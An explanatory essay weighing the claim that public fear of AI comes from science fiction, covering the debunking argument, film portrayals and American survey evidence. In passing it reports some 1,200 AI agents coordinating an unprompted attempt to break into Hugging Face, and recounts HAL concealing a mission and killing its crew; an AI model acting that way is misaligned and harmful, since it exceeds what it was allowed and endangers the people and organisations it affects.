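# Does fear of AI come from science fiction? The debunking explanation and its evidence

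## What is the claim that fear of AI comes from science fiction?

Many people who think the public worries too much about artificial intelligence (AI) blame films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which machines turn on human beings. On this view, audiences come to fear the machines in films and then apply that fear to real computers, which have little in common with the fictional ones. Technology executives, AI researchers and at least one famous science fiction writer have made this argument, usually to persuade someone that the fear should be given little weight.

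Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made the claim bluntly in July 2026, in an interview aimed at policymakers in Washington. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) quotes him warning them against "some kind of artificial intelligence future that is just not true — it's science fiction". On the podcast No Priors, he also mentioned the influence of the stories. TechRadar quotes him as saying, "Many of us grew up and enjoyed science fiction, but it's not helpful."

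### The argument in steps

This kind of argument is called a *debunking explanation*. It is meant to show that people lack good reason for a belief by explaining why they hold it.

1. Science fiction produces or sustains the public's fear of AI (the *causal premise*).
2. Science fiction writers would tell the same stories about AI whether or not AI was dangerous (the *off-track premise*).
3. So the fear is no sign of danger, and it deserves no weight.

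The argument needs both premises, that people got their fear of AI from films and that film-makers invented their plots. If film-makers had instead based their plots on sound engineering advice, the films would be passing on a warning. If nobody got their fear from films, the invented plots would have no bearing on whether the fear was reasonable.

BBC News' *Why Terminator*, a 2019 report on AI researchers' irritation at a new film in the series, compares the Terminator films to *Jaws*, which shaped many people's opinions of sharks in a way that did not match the science. The comparison only partly fits, because biologists can check the fear of sharks against a count of actual attacks, while nobody has such a record for a machine takeover. The claim that the films are wrong about AI therefore needs other support. One argument is that a thriller needs a villain, and another is that a screenwriter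 in 1984 knew nothing about the AI systems of the 2020s. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun have added that films give machines a survival instinct, which animals owe to evolution and which machines would lack.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the fear gives no reason to believe in the danger. Anyone who concludes from this that AI is safe commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false merely by where the belief in it came from. Careful writers avoid this mistake. Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, offers her own debunking explanation in the Los Angeles Times article *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, but grants that nothing in it proves a robot rebellion impossible.

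People in this debate often use "science fiction" to mean "untrue" or "not yet possible", which is different from claiming that fiction causes fear of AI. When an analyst at Gartner (2015), a technology research firm, called machine self-awareness "still the stuff of science fiction", he was describing the limits of known technology. Whether he was right doesn't depend on what films people had watched. Huang's July remark reads the same way, but his podcast remark is about science fiction's influence.

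The researchers who spoke to the BBC combined the claim that fear of AI comes from films with direct arguments against the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that the best systems of the day could not have controlled the body of a mouse. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said that progress still came in very specific skills within controlled domains. Unlike the claim about films, these arguments go out of date as AI improves. AI systems have since moved well past playing Go and recognising faces, and Bengio now warns of losing control of them.

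### Origin, amplifier or vocabulary

"Comes from" is a loose phrase, and how much the argument can achieve depends on how one tightens it.

In its strongest form, the causal premise is that fiction is the *origin* of the fear, and that people would not be afraid without the stories. Anthony Bradley, a vice-president in Gartner's AI research group, has said something close to this. Trusted Reviews reports his view that AI is scary only because people base their expectations on popular fiction. If the origin version is true, people with little *science fiction exposure* (how much of it they have watched or read) should be nearly free of the fear. The fear should also appear in a society after the stories do, and nearly all the reasons people give for being afraid should trace back to a film.

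Older legends count against this version. Berent points out that the golem, a clay automaton that kabbalistic magic brings to life, was rebelling in legend hundreds of years before Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. She traces both the stories and the fear to people's habit of intuitively sorting the world into objects, which move only when something pushes them, and agents, which have minds and move themselves. A machine that seems to think fits neither class, so people credit it with a mind and then find it menacing. If she is right, the films result from the fear. A defender of the origin version could reply that the golem is fiction too, though that stretches "science fiction" to cover most of folklore.

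Fiction might instead amplify a fear that has other sources. An essay in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, argues that people fear what they do not understand, and that science fiction writers made them receptive to a fear that films then strengthened. According to an Aberystwyth University page on his work, the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov similarly thought that the Frankenstein story had enormous influence partly because it expressed a deep-seated fear of dangerous knowledge. The page also quotes him on a source of fear that does not depend on fiction. He wrote that a machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion" as human control over it decreases.

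To support the amplifier version, researchers would need to find that people exposed to more science fiction are more afraid of AI than otherwise similar people who are exposed to less. The people compared must be similar because of *confounders*, third factors that influence both exposure and attitude and so produce a correlation between them. For example, someone who follows technology closely may watch more science fiction and also worry more about AI, without one causing the other. An experiment that randomly assigns people to watch a film avoids this problem. Both kinds of study need to measure the size of the effect, because amplification discredits only the part of the fear that fiction added, and the rest still needs an answer.

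In the weakest version of the claim, fiction supplies only a *vocabulary*, the words and pictures people use to express a fear they have for other reasons. *Cineplexity* (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, 2026), a conversation on American public radio about killer-AI films, contains an example. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, uses *Ex Machina*, in which a robot wins a young man's trust and then leaves him locked in a building to die, to explain what unnerved him about a real event. Some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated an attempt to break into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do that, he says, and people do not always know how these machines will behave.

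If the vocabulary version is correct, people will mention films freely, but when asked why they are afraid, they will give reasons that don't depend on the films. Replacing a cinematic phrase such as "killer robots" with a neutral one should leave their answers roughly the same. The debunking explanation would then fail, because people would still be afraid without the vocabulary.

Some observations fit more than one version of the claim. In an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, Emilia Javorsky says that people who try to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of the scheming machine of fiction. This may be because films taught them to be afraid, or just because films are where most people have seen a powerful AI.

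### Which fears, and whose

"Fear of AI" covers several different fears. The debunking explanation best fits the fear of machine takeover, which is the one films portray.

Autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision, are a mixed case because military AI appears in both science fiction and the news. Terminators are autonomous weapons, and Reynolds (2023) notes research on how science fiction stories have served groups that want to ban "killer robots". Scott Detrow, a longtime fan of the *Terminator* films, said in the radio conversation with Brumfiel that they now feel relevant to real life, partly because of the growing use of AI to control drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Two of the academics in the BBC report, Neil Lawrence and Joanna Bryson, thought a *Terminator* film might do some good by getting people to think about future wars.

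Fear of losing jobs to AI owes much less to films. The INSEAD essay cites British textile workers' attempts to destroy mechanised looms, which it dates to the late 18th century, and the recent warnings have come from the heads of AI companies. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, complained in Fortune (2026) that "Dario and Sam" (Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI) had begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss only after the damage to public trust was done. Huang nonetheless dismissed both fears together in his July interview, calling human extinction and the loss of half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He may be right about the jobs, but science fiction films are unlikely to be why anyone believed they would be lost.

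The BBC report describes surveillance and misinformation as harms already under way, with facial recognition tracking Uighurs in China, bots manipulating elections and deepfake videos in circulation. Surveillance also has a famous fiction, George Orwell's *1984*. Sacks told the a16z podcast that the AI danger he saw was closer to that novel than to James Cameron's *The Terminator*, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. He meant AI that lies and rewrites history to serve a political agenda. The existence of *1984* is hardly a reason to dismiss that worry, and anyone who dismisses another worry because *The Terminator* exists needs to explain how the two cases differ.

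The causal premise is about the public, and a survey of the public cannot show why people who build AI systems worry about them. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that those who build the technology "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. His post does not show how many of his colleagues agree, but those who agree work with the systems every day, which gives them a possible source of fear that most cinema audiences lack.

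Experts have presumably seen the films too. Huang's "many of us" seems to include his own industry, and the longer complaint that PC Gamer quotes from the same podcast is about "very well respected people who have painted a doomer narrative". Officials may also be influenced. Reynolds mentions work suggesting that popular culture and science fiction shaped how policymakers thought about Cold War security. If so, fiction could affect the public indirectly, by impressing experts who then alarm everyone else. But a person who believes a warning because a specialist gave it is relying on the specialist, so debunking that belief would require showing that the specialist had no better grounds than a film.

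### Who makes the claim, and why

Asimov's version is the oldest of those discussed here. He gave the name "Frankenstein complex" to "the unreasoning human fear of robots", and from 1939 he wrote stories meant to combat it, with robots as servants and friends. He accepted that machines could be dangerous, but argued that robots could have safety features like other artifacts, just as knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and electric wiring has insulation. The safety features he invented for his fictional robots, the Three Laws of Robotics, first appeared explicitly in a 1942 story. Whether people really have a Frankenstein complex is still disputed, as Robohub notes, although robotics researchers have devised a formal measure of it.

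Business writers tend to worry that useful technology will go to waste. Bradley compared AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, to the cotton gin because both do only one job. He argued that the program would fail if the shape of the board changed slightly. In his view, fear of a general intelligence quite unlike the AI then in development was holding back specific systems that could help people. IBM's *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films* complains more mildly that the darker plots "could be undermining AI literacy".

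The academics mostly want people to worry about other harms from AI. Bengio told the BBC that people should be more concerned with how humans abuse the power that AI offers, and Bryson said that AI was already helping to destroy democracies and corrupt economies. Berent fears that improbable scenarios draw attention away from pressing and preventable problems, and she wants governments to regulate AI "aggressively". None of the three calls these fears science fiction in order to argue for less regulation.

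In a *New York Times* essay, Ed Finn called the killer-robot story "a dangerous way to think about A.I.", arguing that stories influence the choices people make about how such systems should operate. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who quote him on the site Good Authority, had just run a survey experiment to test that assumption. They also report that supporters of autonomous weapons use the idea to help their own side, accusing those who want a ban of borrowing from popular culture to "scaremonger".

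The statements of 2025 and 2026 matter more in practice because the White House has listened to the speakers. Huang argues that overreaction would slow the adoption of AI and weaken American competitiveness. On the podcast he added that constant talk of doom scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, though he granted that the pessimists say "a lot of very sensible things". Axios points out that he has an interest in the matter, since Nvidia sells more chips as AI grows and faces fewer restrictions. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

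Sacks gave a similar reason in January 2026, while he was still in office, in a warning reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026). *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his charge that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it had turned the public against AI, an explanation of the pessimism that had little to do with films. By September 2026, Huang was also offering a commercial explanation, that the fears served to generate cybersecurity business.

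These are also debunking explanations, but they attribute the fear to money rather than films. They compete with the science fiction explanation, because to the extent that paid campaigners or company salesmen frightened the public, the fear did not come from Hollywood. The accusations also differ, since a filmgoer who fears a takeover is sincere and perhaps mistaken, whereas a company that invents a danger to sell protection against it is lying. Coxon denied the second accusation in the post ("This is not a marketing stunt"), but a sincere fear could still have come from a film.

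## How does fiction portray AI, and how could a story change what people believe?

Films can only be to blame for the fear of AI if they portray AI as frightening. Counts of film robots give a more mixed picture than many people assume. A short 2025 video from the German broadcaster DW, for example, is titled *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies*.

### Friendly machines and hostile ones

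In 134 popular science fiction titles rated above 5 on the film site IMDb, nearly all of them in English, 59 robots work as servants or assistants, and 49 of those stay loyal to their owners. Helpful machines on screen include Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, Jarvis, the AI assistant in *Iron Man*, and WALL-E, a small robot who collects rubbish. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a murderous exception. But servants are the robots one would most expect to be loyal, so the figure overstates the loyalty of film robots as a whole. It also gives every robot the same weight, although audiences may remember one murderous computer longer than several helpful robots.

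*Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) analysed 34 popular films and franchises featuring social robots (robots that interact with people). The films tended to emphasise either a robot's extraordinary social abilities or its violent and destructive motives, and sociable robots were slightly more common. The human characters therefore tended to become the robots' friends or enemies.

How fiction portrays AI depends largely on the type of story. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) sorts AI films into those three groups. The AI is evil in threat stories and good in liberation stories, while relationship stories are more ambivalent. Romances and parent-child bonds with an AI fail after a while, but a friendship may begin with the human rejecting the machine and improve once the two share a mission.

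Films about machines as clever as people are darker. An article in The Conversation, which draws on more than 50 films about "strong", or human-level, AI, reports that fear of AI stayed "remarkably consistent" over the decades, while film-makers' other preoccupations moved from video games to the internet. These films matter most for the fear of a takeover. People don't generally expect a droid like R2-D2 to seize power, so even many friendly droids do little to offset Skynet, the military network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Film-makers still create AI villains. A recent one in *Mission: Impossible*, the Entity, has a master plan but little other character, according to Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*.

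Yet even the most famous AI villains sometimes help people. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) follows three film series past their first instalments. HAL kills four astronauts in *2001*, but the sequel explains that orders to hide the mission's purpose had clashed with its basic programming, and HAL is destroyed helping a new crew escape. In the second *Terminator* film, a reprogrammed Terminator protects the boy Skynet wants dead. In the third *Matrix* film, the hero allies himself with the machines against a rogue program. Someone who watched all of these could conclude that AI is dangerous or, more hopefully, that it is dangerous until somebody fixes its instructions.

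The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from Britain's academy of sciences, also describes AI stories in the English-speaking West as tending to extremes. Each large hope in these stories has a matching fear. AI might free people from work or make them obsolete, and it might keep them company or alienate them from one another. The report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, so most of it is expert opinion rather than measurement. But one workshop heard an analysis of a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

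Members of the public also raised worries about control when the Society brought them together with scientists to discuss machine learning. Films may have taught them this worry, or film-makers and the public may find the loss of control frightening for the same reason, as Asimov supposed.

The report also explains why fictional AIs so often have human bodies. Films need something to show, and audiences identify easily with a robot when a human actor plays it. Fiction may therefore be a poor source of fear about the AI most people now use, which has no body. HAL is an exception among fictional AIs, as is Skynet for much of the time, although Skynet acts on screen mostly through the Terminators.

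Most people have seen some of these films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites two surveys. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In a survey by the investment firm Blumberg Capital, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The second also groups films with social media, so it cannot show how many people learn about AI from fiction.

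### What people were reading in the news

For years, news coverage portrayed AI more favourably than films did. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Fast and Horvitz (2017), which found that *New York Times* coverage over three decades was more often positive than negative, although worries about ethics and loss of control had grown in the later years. Kelley and colleagues mention another analysis that did not support the idea that news coverage of AI was negative. Obozintsev examined 64 items from three major newspapers and a cable news network and found that most presented AI favourably.

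The tone of news coverage seems to have worsened after ChatGPT's launch. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) compared headlines in major newspapers from before and after the launch, and found more stories about AI, and more negative ones, afterwards. Regional papers drove the rise in an index of "AI anxiety". None of these studies covers 2025 or 2026, when reporters also had the warnings of AI company chiefs and the attack on Hugging Face to write about, so we can't use the older finding to judge what people read today.

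While news coverage of AI was mostly favourable, there was some reason to suspect that the public's fear came from fiction. Once coverage turns darker, the news becomes a rival explanation, and a headline can be alarming because of a real event.

Coverage also differs between countries. Curran, Sun and Hong (2019) compared 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and found that the Chinese papers more often portrayed the program as unthreatening. The sample is small and concerns a board game, but it suggests that audiences in different countries may grow up with different media portrayals of AI.

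### How a story could change a belief

*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a 2026 review of English-language research, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its influence on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context. A frightening film therefore does not automatically make its audience afraid. Researchers have proposed several ways a story might change a belief, and each would lead us to expect fear in different people.

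The slowest is *cultivation*. In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues proposed that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. Viewers absorb a portrayal that recurs for years, without any single programme having to persuade them, and then draw on it when judging something they have little experience of. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres, including science fiction.

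If cultivation explains the fear of AI, the most frightened people should be those who have watched the most fiction about threatening AI over many years, and one more film should hardly affect them. By the same logic, years of *Star Trek* should make people fonder of androids, so the total hours of science fiction someone has watched are a poor measure of how much threatening AI they have seen. Research on attitudes to science in general has the same problem. Television tends to show scientists as good and science as dangerous, and studies have linked heavy viewing both to reservations about science and to faith in its promise.

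A single film might be enough to change a viewer's beliefs if the viewer is sufficiently absorbed, a state that psychologists call *narrative transportation*. Absorbed viewers are picturing the events and feeling for the characters, so they have less attention left to raise objections, such as asking how a defence network came to run its own robot factories. They therefore argue less with the story's message, and may still believe some of it after the film ends.

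On this account, fear of AI should depend more on how absorbed people are in a story than on how many hours they watch. If two people watch *The Terminator* together, the one who is gripped should leave more worried about AI than the one who is bored. Researchers can test this by asking people how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt.

Bilandzic and Busselle (2008), in *Transportation and Transportability in the Cultivation of Genre-Consistent Attitudes and Estimates*, found that people who are generally easily absorbed in stories were more absorbed by particular genres, including science fiction. Their absorption predicted attitudes that matched the genre in some cases but not in others. It is also difficult to decide what message an AI film conveys. For example, viewers absorbed in the second *Terminator* film spend much of it hoping that a machine will survive.

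A third way stories could change beliefs is through memory. People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Someone who wonders whether AI will turn on humanity thinks of Skynet at once, and takes that ease as a sign that AI could well do so.

The effect here depends on how recent and vivid the example is. Fear should rise after someone watches a film, or even hears it mentioned, and fade as the memory does. It should also be strongest in people who have few other examples of AI to think of. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to tidy up emails, by contrast, has a more mundane example to draw on.

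Research at Penn State doesn't fit well with the simplest version of this idea. Older adults who could recall more robots from films had more positive attitudes towards robots, regardless of what the robots they recalled were like. Perhaps familiarity is reassuring even when the robot is a killer, or perhaps people who like robots remember more of them. Also, the researchers were asking about robots that people might use, and someone can want a robot helper and still think a machine takeover is likely.

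Finally, films and news might influence beliefs together. A news *frame* is the central idea around which a journalist organises a subject, and it suggests what is at stake. Obozintsev found that the two most common frames in coverage of AI were social progress, which presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve life, and *Pandora's box*, which presents it as a source of catastrophe or as out of control.

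According to research that Obozintsev reviews, a frame influences readers only if they already have the relevant idea in memory, it comes to mind as they read, and they think it applies. Films could supply that idea. Someone who has seen *2001* and then reads about an AI system that ignored its instructions already has a picture of where this might lead. Journalists often make the connection themselves by mentioning HAL, Skynet or the *Matrix* when they discuss AI.

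If this is the main route, the film and the article may each have little effect alone. The most frightened people should be those who know the films and also follow alarming news. Their fear should grow when the news gets worse, and much less when a new film opens. People who know little about AI should be easier to influence, because they have fewer ideas of their own with which to question the frame.

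The favourable coverage of earlier years does not rule this out, because a few Pandora's box stories may have outweighed many cheerful ones. Some research on risk has found that people trust negative messages more than positive ones. But Obozintsev also cites Cobb (2005) as an exception, which found that Americans remained favourable to nanotechnology after seeing negative frames, and that positive frames sometimes worked almost as well. Fiction also supplies images that fit the social progress frame, such as Jarvis.

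### How large an effect to expect

Researchers have pooled many studies of cultivation and of persuasion by stories, mostly on subjects other than AI. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined five decades of cultivation research and found an average correlation of about 0.1 between how much television people watch and how closely their beliefs match what television shows. *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs in line with it.

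Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% and a correlation of 0.17 for about 3%. If science fiction exposure were related to fear of AI at 0.10, the typical strength in cultivation research, 99% of the variation in fear would be due to other things, including temperament, occupation, politics and measurement error. The share caused by science fiction could be even smaller than these figures because of confounders.

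A correlation that explains one per cent of the variation in fear can still amount to a lot of people. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, half watch a lot of science fiction, half watch little, and half of the whole population is afraid of AI. With a correlation of 0.10, 55% of the heavy viewers and 45% of the light viewers would be afraid, or 27.5 million people against 22.5 million. If films caused the entire gap, heavy viewing would have frightened 5 million people who would otherwise have been calm, enough to swing an election. The other 45 million would have been afraid even if everyone had watched as little as the light viewers.

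A small difference in average fear makes a larger proportional difference in the number of very frightened people. If fear follows a bell curve in both groups, a correlation of 0.10 puts the average heavy viewer about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) above the average light viewer. If only 2.3% of light viewers exceed some high level of fear, about 3.6% of heavy viewers would exceed it, which is over 50% more. If the most frightened people are also the ones who write to politicians and join campaigns, a weak influence on the average viewer could noticeably affect politics.

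Defenders of the causal premise can also argue that these studies underestimate cultivation. The studies compare people who have seen a lot with people who have seen little, and the comparison fails if everyone has seen much the same. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking would no longer distinguish the people who got it from those who did not.

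In the CBS survey, 19% had seen none of the listed AI films, but they had probably come across the Terminator anyway, through jokes, advertisements and the pictures that editors put beside articles about AI. If so, the survey's supposedly unexposed group has been exposed too, and the gap between them and the heavy viewers will be smaller than the full effect of the films.

This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the causal premise harder to test, because a weak correlation no longer counts against the premise. Its defenders need to name some other observation that would. They could compare countries or decades with different stories, although these also differ in many other ways. And if everyone has absorbed the same films, the films alone cannot explain why only some people fear AI.

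## Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

If films have amplified the fear of AI, people who watch a lot of science fiction should be more afraid than otherwise similar people who watch little. Researchers in the United States have tested this by asking people how often they watch science fiction and what they think of AI or robots, then measuring the correlation between the answers. One large survey found that heavier viewers were slightly more afraid. In the others, heavier viewers mostly either felt the same as lighter viewers or were keener on the technology, although in one case they were also more worried about it.

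### A small link with fear

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from the annual Chapman Survey of American Fears. In May 2015, 1,541 adults from a panel recruited at random to represent the country rated how afraid they were of AI, of robots that make their own decisions, of robots replacing people at work, and of people trusting AI to do work. The average was 1.93 on a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). About 26% of respondents fell into groups whose typical answer was "afraid" or "very afraid".

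People who watched more science fiction tended to be more afraid of AI, but the correlation was only 0.06, weaker than the 0.1 typical of cultivation research. In the hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 53% of heavy viewers and 47% of light viewers would be afraid, compared with 55% and 45% if the correlation were 0.1. The link remained after the researchers controlled for sex, age, education, income and employment, but viewing then explained only an extra 0.4% of the variation in fear. Education had a stronger correlation with fear (−0.13), and less educated people tended to be more afraid.

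The question about viewing was crude because it grouped science fiction with fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so a devoted fan of vampire dramas counted as heavily exposed. A defender of the causal premise can fairly say that a better question would have revealed a stronger link. Random error in people's answers pulls a correlation towards zero, and there is a standard way to correct for it. If half the variation in the answers about viewing were random error, the true correlation would be about 0.09. But that correction doesn't fix the mixing of genres. To fix that, researchers would have to ask about films with AI in them.

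A correlation as small as 0.06 could also arise without any influence from films. People who were afraid of robots and AI also tended to be afraid of drones (a correlation of 0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23). Drones and unemployment have some connection with robots, but loneliness has much less. Some people may worry more than others, or choose higher numbers on any questionnaire scale. People who choose higher numbers would appear both to watch more science fiction and to be more afraid. The researchers did not control for general fearfulness when they tested the link with science fiction.

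The survey also cannot show which fear the viewers had more of, because respondents answered its four questions so similarly that the researchers combined them into one score. Two of those questions were about machines doing people's work, a fear that films do little to create.

### Does believing the films go with believing in a takeover?

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, selected to match the population in age, education and gender. When respondents picked from a list of things AI can do, 228 (19%) chose "take over the world" and 624 (51%) chose "replace human jobs".

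If the belief in a takeover came from films, it should have been more common among people who learn about AI from entertainment. Nader and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those people and everyone else. (A difference is usually called *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.) People who learned about AI from entertainment were more likely to think that it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who learned about it from the news. Many respondents used both sources, so it is hard to isolate the influence of either.

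A second test gave the debunking explanation some apparent support. The paper reports that 24% of respondents who thought entertainment media depict AI realistically believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who thought the depictions unrealistic.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.005 for this difference, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in only one survey in 200. But the counts printed beside it give a p-value of about 0.19, or roughly one survey in five, so the gap is not significant by the usual standard. Either the reported p-value or one of the counts must be wrong.

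People who found the depictions realistic were also more hopeful about AI. Among respondents who were either optimistic or pessimistic about its future, 83% of those who found the depictions realistic were optimistic, against 64% of those who didn't. They were less likely to think AI could replace human jobs (54% against 69%) and far more likely to think they could become fond of an AI (42% against 15%). So if taking films seriously makes people more likely to believe in killer robots, it also seems to make them more likely to think they could become fond of an AI, and the second effect is larger.

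It is also unclear which belief came first. A person who already thinks that AI could seize power, perhaps after reading a philosopher, has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Someone else might have watched the film many times and found it absurd. Among the respondents who rated the *Terminator* films, 35% called the AI in them realistic and 49% called it unrealistic, though presumably all of them had seen the films.

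### The same people, interviewed twice

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues questioned a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. This design, called a *panel survey*, can show whether people's attitudes changed, which a single round of interviews can't.

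Each time, respondents said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged the three answers into a scale from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive). The average in March was 2.53, which is slightly favourable. In March, respondents also said how often they watched science fiction shows and films, choosing one of four answers from "less than a few times a month" to "nearly every day".

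Brewer and colleagues then used *regression* to estimate how support differs between people who watch different amounts of science fiction but are alike in the other ways measured. Those included age, sex, education, income, race, religion, politics, trust in scientific authority, reliance on technology and how often people followed technology news. The result is a coefficient, *b*, the difference in support for each step up in viewing.

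In March, each step up in science fiction viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support for AI on a five-point scale (*b*, not significant). Three steps separate the lightest viewers from the heaviest, so the heaviest were an estimated 0.12 points more supportive. Allowing for sampling error, the plausible range is about zero to 0.08 points per step. Almost none of this range fits the debunking explanation, which predicts that heavier viewers support AI less.

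The researchers also tested whether viewing in March predicted support in the autumn among people who had started with the same level of support. The effect was again not significant (*b* = 0.02, with a plausible range from about −0.04 to 0.08). At the low end of that range, support would have fallen by about an eighth of a point more over six months among people who watched science fiction nearly every day than among those who hardly watched any. Other traits had clearer effects. For instance, women's support fell by 0.22 points relative to men's, while support rose by 0.10 points for each step up the scale for following technology news.

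Six months may be too short for the second test to detect an effect, since cultivation is supposed to take years. Someone who was 45 in 2020 may have first seen *The Terminator* as a teenager, and any effect on their views would have come long before the first interview. This is a reasonable objection to the second test, but it doesn't apply to the first. If the causal premise were true, a lifetime of frightening films should already have lowered people's support by March.

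A better objection is that these questions measured support for AI rather than fear of it. A person may want more AI research and still fear where it will lead, as some AI researchers do. But a question in March came closer to measuring fear. Respondents gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence, and the researchers noted which answers fitted the Pandora's box frame, such as a takeover, mass surveillance or simply "scary".

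Heavier viewers were no more likely to give such an answer. They were more likely to mention a film or a fictional character, and the odds rose by about a third for each step up in viewing. But people who mentioned fiction were no less supportive of AI than people who didn't. This roughly fits the vocabulary version of the claim, in which science fiction gives people examples to cite without making them more hostile to AI.

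Following technology news did predict Pandora's box answers. The odds of giving one rose by 34% for each step up in how often people followed it. This survey therefore gives more reason to blame technology journalism than science fiction for alarming thoughts about AI. But news followers were also more likely to describe AI as a form of progress, and more supportive of it overall. Perhaps people who follow the subject closely can name more of its dangers and more of its benefits.

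### Why the raw figures mislead

The University of Delaware announced some simpler results before the researchers published their regressions. Its *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reported that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who did not watch science fiction. Paul Brewer, who co-led the survey, called this "particularly fascinating" because science fiction films often portray AI negatively.

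These figures could mean that science fiction makes people like AI, which would count against the debunking explanation, but the gap could also come from a confounder. Suppose that 80% of technology enthusiasts and 40% of other people want more AI development, regardless of what they watch. Suppose also that, because enthusiasts like stories about technology, they make up 67.5% of frequent viewers and 37.5% of non-viewers. Then 67% of frequent viewers and 55% of non-viewers would want more AI development, as in the survey, even though the films had changed nobody's mind.

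The regression supports this kind of explanation. Among people with similar education, income, trust in science and interest in technology, the difference between heavy and light viewers was too small to distinguish from zero. The percentages come from one question and the regression used three, so the two results are not perfectly comparable, but the change is large enough that confounding probably accounts for much of the original gap.

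Holding other factors constant can also hide some of science fiction's effect. Someone might watch *Star Trek*, become interested in technology, start following technology news and end up favouring AI. Science fiction would have caused that change, but in a regression that holds news consumption constant, it would appear as an effect of the news. Similarly, films about reckless inventors might make viewers trust scientists less and therefore support AI less, and holding trust in science constant would hide that effect.

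Before any adjustment, frequent viewers were keener on AI by 12 percentage points, and that raw figure includes every indirect effect of this kind. If films were turning large numbers of people against AI by making them distrust science, frequent viewers should have been less keen, unless they started out so favourable to AI that they remained keener even after the films had put them off. That is possible, but this survey gives no reason to believe it.

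### Fans who follow the news and fans who talk

An average close to zero can result from opposite effects on different people. Brewer and colleagues looked for these by testing *interactions*, in which the link between one habit and support for AI depends on another habit. They found three, two of which involved science fiction.

The first was with technology news. Among people who hardly ever followed it, predicted support in the autumn was similar for those who hardly watched science fiction (2.33) and regular viewers (2.40). Among people who followed technology news regularly, the figures were 2.30 and 2.89. So regular viewers who also followed technology news became more favourable to AI.

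The researchers had predicted this because news coverage was fairly positive at the time. They examined 114 stories from major American newspapers and broadcasters between March and October 2020, and found that 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. They suggest that favourable news reminded people of friendly fictional machines and made hostile ones seem far-fetched. This fits the idea that films and news jointly shape attitudes to AI, and it implies that the effect could reverse if coverage became more negative. Coverage now seems to have done so, and a similar panel might find that fans who follow the news are turning against AI.

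The second interaction is the study's best support for the debunking explanation. Among people who hardly watched science fiction, talking about new technology with family, friends and colleagues made little difference. Their predicted support was 2.59 if they hardly ever did so and 2.48 if they regularly did. Among science fiction fans, it was 2.65 for those who hardly ever talked about technology and 1.77 for those who regularly did. The last score is below the midpoint of the scale, so fans who regularly talked about technology leaned against AI, and they had moved in that direction since March.

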